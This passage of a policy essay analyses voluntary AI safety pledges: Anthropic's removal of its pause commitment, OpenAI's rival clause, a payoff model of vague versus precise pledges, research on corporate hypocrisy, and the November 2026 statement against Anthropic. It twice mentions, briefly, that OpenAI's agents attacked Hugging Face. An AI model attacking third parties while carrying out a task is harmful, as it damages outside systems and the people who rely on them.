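| Checkable replacement | Partly, through regular risk reports | Partly, through a public admission |

Anthropic released version 3.0 without a month's notice, and readers then found that one of its thresholds was ambiguous. The threshold referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, which could mean progress in AI's abilities or in researchers' productivity. Anthropic fixed the wording five weeks later. That notice would have let the same readers find the problem before the policy took effect.

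It is also odd that Anthropic didn't publish a marked-up copy of the complete rewrite, since it did for the small changes in versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. Such a copy would have been almost unreadable, but a table of old and new promises would have shown at once that the general duty to pause had been removed.

Both companies changed their policies when a threshold was close. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its latest model hadn't reached the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed the pause from its policy. In February 2025 OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats (quoted in METR's comparison of frameworks). About seven weeks later it added the clause about rivals. Neither company had announced that a model had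 crossed the threshold, and Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. The freeze described above would have required Anthropic, and probably OpenAI, to wait.

Anthropic has a better process than OpenAI for approving changes to its policy, but its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose the changes, and the trust is only consulted. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Giving the trust a veto over any weakening of the policy would be a natural next step.

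The freeze is the hardest step to defend. If tests are as inconclusive as Anthropic reports, a company might be unable for years to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and would have to keep following a rule that everyone agrees is bad. One remedy is to let an independent reviewer lift the freeze after publishing its reasons. The new rule would apply only to models the company hasn't started training, so the company could correct a mistake without using the correction to release the model that made the old promise inconvenient.

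## Good press now and credibility later

A company gets credit for a pledge on the day it signs, but faces consequences for breaking it months or years later, if at all. When Trump announced the 2026 accord, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", Basu reported, although the text set no date for them to start.

### Who signs, and who keeps the promise

A company that compares what it gives up by keeping a promise with what it expects to lose by breaking it has already signed. Which companies sign in the first place also depends on the reward for signing.

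Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains 10 points from signing a pledge, through good press, easier hiring and goodwill from officials. It loses 6 points if it keeps the promise and 20 if outsiders expose a breach. Outsiders expose one in ten breaches of a vague pledge, because the company can usually argue that it kept its word, and eight in ten breaches of a precise one.

| Choice | Vague pledge | Precise pledge |
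|---|---|---|
| Sign and keep it, at a cost of 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Sign and keep it, at a cost of 12 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Sign and break it | 10 − (0.1 × 20) = 8 | 10 − (0.8 × 20) = −6 |
| Don't sign | 0 | 0 |

A company with a cost of 6 does best by signing the vague pledge and breaking it. If it signs the precise one, it does better by keeping it. A company with a cost of 12, perhaps because it has neglected safety for years, also signs the vague pledge and breaks it. But it does not sign the precise one, because it would lose 2 by keeping it and 6 by breaking it.

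Outsiders therefore learn more from a precise pledge. If five companies have a cost of 6 and five have a cost of 12, all ten sign the vague pledge, and nobody can tell the two groups apart. Only the five with a cost of 6 sign the precise one.

Slightly more precise wording isn't enough to prevent bluffing. If outsiders catch 40% of breaches, breaking the pledge is still worth 2, so the careless company signs and cheats while the careful one keeps its word. With these numbers, bluffing stops being worthwhile only when the chance of exposure exceeds 50%.

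If the press covers both pledges equally favorably, even the careful company prefers the vague one, which is worth 8 to it instead of 4. It would prefer the precise pledge only if that pledge earned it more than 4 extra. Journalists who report every signing in the same tone therefore reward vague wording, probably without meaning to.

The model has at least two flaws. First, it counts the whole loss against the company that breaks the pledge, but the public may blame the industry. If half of the loss of 20 falls on other signatories, signing even the precise pledge and then breaking it is worth 2, so the careless company signs after all.

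The model also leaves out companies that keep promises for their own reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed if-then commitments and now works at Anthropic, describes one such reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He believes Anthropic's written policy led it to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than it otherwise would have. The work needed many departments with different priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. If he is right, a promise can change a company's behaviour even when nobody outside is checking, though he is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

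### Do people punish a broken promise?

The most important number in the model, the 20, is also the hardest to measure. Experiments suggest that people think worse of a company that contradicts itself. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate hypocrisy*, gave people conflicting information about a company's stated standards and its conduct, and varied the order. People saw more hypocrisy when the statement came before the bad conduct than when it came after. A safety pledge always comes before the conduct that breaks it, so a signatory that breaks its pledge should expect the harsher judgement.

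Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, distinguish between companies that look hypocritical because they deceive and those that look hypocritical merely because they are inconsistent. A company that simply forgot a deadline can therefore look hypocritical without meaning to deceive anyone. But people's opinions of a company in an experiment are a poor guide to whether they will cancel a subscription, especially if they need the product for work.

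Evidence from real pledges is less encouraging. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, a lobbying group of American chief executives, declared that a corporation should deliver value to workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. It had 181 signatories, according to a research brief from Columbia Business School (2024). In *Is There Real Virtue Behind the Business Roundtable's Signaling?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2019) compared the publicly traded signatories with non-signatories of similar size and financial performance in the same industries. They found that the signatories had more violations of federal rules in a database kept by the nonprofit Good Jobs First.

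The full study, Raghunandan and Rajgopal's *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (2024), found no evidence that signatories treated these groups better before or after signing. The comparison can't show that signing made companies behave worse, and a violations database includes only what regulators catch. But the result is consistent with the model's description of a vague pledge, where a signature carries almost no information.

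*CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* reaches a more favorable conclusion about the same declaration. Signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and they had higher environmental and social scores, both in 2019 and later. The two results can both be true, because such scores depend partly on what companies disclose about themselves, and a large company can have excellent disclosure and a long list of fines. Violations are the better measure for judging an AI pledge because they record what companies did.

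Climate targets offer a more direct test because many had deadlines. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. About 9% of the companies failed, and another 31% stopped mentioning their targets, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had met them. The researchers found news coverage of only three failures. Media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when the companies announced their targets, but the researchers found no significant reaction in either, or in share prices, when companies failed.

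In the model's terms, those companies gained the 10 and hardly ever lost the 20. Their targets were often quite precise. A number and a date make exposure possible, but somebody still has to look up the result and publish it. In another version of the brief from Columbia Business School, Rajgopal advises customers to apply the pressure until an enforceable mechanism exists, as they did when they boycotted Nike. He admits they can act only on the information they can get.

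### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

There is no similar study of AI pledges, but there is one prominent case. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but they singled it out because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and, they argue, uses that reputation for commercial and political gain.

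Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists three charges against Anthropic from the centre's announcement: that it warns about AI that improves itself while presenting the same ability to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The facts behind the first charge are mostly public. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that the company's share filing has 93 pages of risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". She also cites a METR report that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. The disagreement is over whether a company can justify moving this fast, despite such risks, by being more careful than its competitors. Nate Soares,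 who signed the statement and posts online as So8res, doesn't claim to know. But he argues that a company that takes on this responsibility must also do everything it can to change the circumstances that make racing seem necessary (So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*).

The second charge is accurate, but the statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges does not fairly describe the February change, which the company announced and explained at length.

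The lobbying charge is harder to settle. Part of the background is a draft federal bill from Anthropic that leaked in October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it stronger than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He also wrote that it would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the company had put ideas it had promoted for months into legal language for a few congressional offices, and that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that when a company circulates a bill, people reasonably take it as what the company is asking for.

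The signatories are an unusual mix. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

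Some signatories want AI to go faster and others want it to stop, so they can't all be angry that Anthropic didn't pause. Many others are eminent in fields far from AI policy. The list is therefore better evidence of how widely people distrust Anthropic's safety claims than of whether each charge is right. A few signatories also have ties to competitors. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded it.

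Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the statement directly. Its closest reply came the next day, when Dario Amodei promised at the Nasdaq opening bell that Anthropic would slow the training and release of its models for "as long as is necessary" to be sure of their safety. Huamani reported that he called this promise unequivocal. But it has no threshold, date or verifier, and Anthropic decides when it is confident, so people who say the company's promises give way under pressure would have to take this one largely on trust.

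Anthropic had defended its record more specifically in September, after a researcher resigned in protest. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### What the statement cost

Anthropic's share offering showed no visible damage. The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

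This is weaker evidence than it looks. Banks usually fix the price of an offering the evening before trading, so investors had only hours to react to the statement. Most had also had weeks to read Anthropic's own warnings about catastrophe, which are more alarming than anything in the statement. Nobody knows how the shares would have traded without the statement.

A longer comparison suggests the same thing. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a blog post, compares the company's funding rounds with its policy changes. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion on 12 February, twelve days before it dropped its promise to pause, and at $965 billion on 28 May. It was worth $1.75 trillion by the end of its first day of trading in November. Better models and rising sales probably explain most of this, so it doesn't show that dropping the promise helped. But if investors penalized Anthropic,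 the effect was too small to see against that growth.

Investors don't seem to have been much harder on OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Basu, the company was reportedly seeking money in late September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from roughly $852 billion in the spring.

Customers' reactions are harder to judge. No figures seem to show customers leaving over the policy change or the statement. In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that businesses kept paying Anthropic's premium prices despite a backlash, but that backlash was about cost and restrictions on use.

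Staff have reacted most visibly, though the best-known departures came before the statement. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic about two weeks before the February change. He wrote that his team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most (Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026)). Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026)).

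Coxon's resignation may have had a larger effect than the statement. Huamani describes Amodei's September essay on slowing down as a response to the resignation, although Amodei gives other reasons in the essay. A company that competes fiercely for a few hundred researchers has good reason to listen when one of them resigns publicly, and much less reason to worry about a mathematician who has never considered working there.

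Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced the delay to its next training run. The critics may have had some influence on the decision, but Amodei didn't credit them, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell whether they did.

### Does promising more bring more punishment?

In July, Anthropic received the highest grade of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Four months later, more than 1,000 people signed a statement against Anthropic, while companies that failed the index faced nothing similar. Anthropic's defenders can reasonably ask whether rivals will conclude that a high grade doesn't protect them from criticism.

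In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their AI but gradually reversed course, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work. All six companies ended up with similar positions, but only the first four can be accused of abandoning an earlier ban.

Karnofsky provides the most direct evidence for the claim that punishing companies for loosening their promises discourages them from making any. He led the February rewrite, and he is frustrated that people treat any loosening of the policy as dishonourable. He writes that he would have pushed for a "very different (and far less ambitious) initial design" in 2023 if he had expected that reaction. He wants people to judge each change on its merits. He argues that rigid promises can tie a company to the wrong safeguard,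 and that staff who find a rule unreasonable tend to follow its wording and forget its purpose. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that its policy was binding.

*A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, a post on a personal blog, welcomes Amodei's admission that there is a substantial chance of disaster, even though building the technology anyway seems inconsistent. If critics attack people for holding true beliefs and acting inconsistently with them, those people can escape the criticism by giving up the beliefs.

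Zvi answers that anger at broken promises was always the enforcement mechanism. The promise to pause had no court or regulator behind it, only the expectation that people would be furious if Anthropic abandoned it. Zvi quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who listed ways Anthropic had benefited from that expectation, including help with recruiting people who worried about safety and with dismissing critics. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting and conceded that he and many colleagues had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were.

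Even when a company is right to change a policy, there is still a case for penalizing it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted the company held to account. The model supports his view up to a point. If exposure carried no penalty, breaking even the precise pledge would have a payoff of 10 and keeping it only 4, so every signature would become worthless.

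What triggers the penalty matters as well as its size. Suppose a company signs the precise pledge in good faith, and then the cost of keeping it rises from 6 to 30. The company will now abandon the pledge, either openly or in secret. If it admits this, exposure is certain and it ends up with 10 − 20 = −10. If it cheats in secret, it can expect −6. Critics who punish an open withdrawal as harshly as a concealed breach therefore give the company a reason to hide what it is doing.

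A better rule is to take back the credit a company got for its pledge if it withdraws openly, and save the full penalty for concealment. The honest company then ends up with 10 − 10 = 0, which is better than −6, so it admits the change. A company that planned from the start to sign, take the credit and withdraw would also gain nothing. In practice, nobody can measure the credit so exactly, and some of it can't be returned, since the people who joined Anthropic because of the promise have already built its models.

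The November statement is largely an attempt to withdraw credit from Anthropic, since it mainly targets the company's reputation for safety. That is a fair response to a withdrawn promise. It would be even fairer if the same people put as much effort into criticising the conduct of companies that never promised anything. Otherwise a rival can avoid most of the criticism by making no promises.

Companies will probably respond by making softer promises rather than none, since a vague pledge still benefits them more than silence. Anthropic replaced its duty to pause partly with goals that it says aren't hard commitments, and its rivals signed a light accord seven months later. Both moves have other explanations, but the model would predict them if companies had learned to fear making precise promises.

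### What other companies and lawmakers lose

A broken promise also makes later promises less valuable, including those by companies that did nothing wrong. Suppose that distrust cuts the reward for signing any pledge from 10 to 5. The careful company would now lose 1 by signing the precise pledge and keeping it, so it doesn't sign. The vague pledge is still worth 3 to a company that breaks it. General cynicism therefore eliminates precise pledges before vague ones. People add to the problem when they dismiss all AI promises as worthless, and can reduce it by reading the clauses and giving more credit to the checkable ones.

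Rivals may loosen their own promises too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives every company a stronger reason to loosen its commitments again. Zvi similarly complains that Anthropic's reasoning encourages companies that never wanted to slow down.

Company pledges could make legislation more or less likely. Karnofsky says that one aim of company frameworks was to try out practices that regulators could later require. This partly worked. Zvi credits Anthropic's policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and California and New York then put the idea into law. Legislators find it easier to require what the largest companies already do.

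Ó hÉigeartaigh suspects that the same promises also delayed stricter rules, because Anthropic's staff used them to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider hard regulation. Thomas disputes this. He says the intention was to show that such rules could work so that governments would adopt them, and that it was useful to find the faults in a voluntary policy before anyone wrote them into law. No one can test whether stricter rules would have come sooner if the promises had not existed in 2023.

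The 2026 accord looks more like a substitute for law. Basu describes it as making industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to a series of alarming safety failures. The accord also gives legislators less to copy than the company frameworks did, because it has no thresholds or test methods. Such a vague pledge can still give politicians as much of an excuse not to act as a precise one would.

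Accidents seem more likely than broken promises to lead governments to legislate. OpenAI asked California for a stronger law after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but no new law appears to have followed when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

### Before signing

Before planning any publicity, a company deciding whether to sign a joint pledge could ask these questions of the people who would have to carry it out.

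1. Could an outsider tell in a year whether the company had kept each clause? If not, the company should ask for clearer wording, because its signature will look the same as a careless rival's.
2. What would the promise cost in a bad week, with a finished model waiting and a competitor already ahead? The company should use that figure, not the cost on signing day.
3. Has someone with the power to delay a launch agreed to use it?
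4. Would the company do the work if nobody reported the signing? If the publicity is the only reason, the reason will be gone within days and the cost will remain.
5. If the company has to withdraw, whom will it tell, and how long beforehand?
6. Would it accept the same clause as a law that also applied to its rivals? A company that wouldn't is probably hoping that the pledge will replace one.

A company that can't risk losing credibility by breaking an ambitious safety pledge should make and keep a smaller one, such as a promise to publish its test results by a fixed date.
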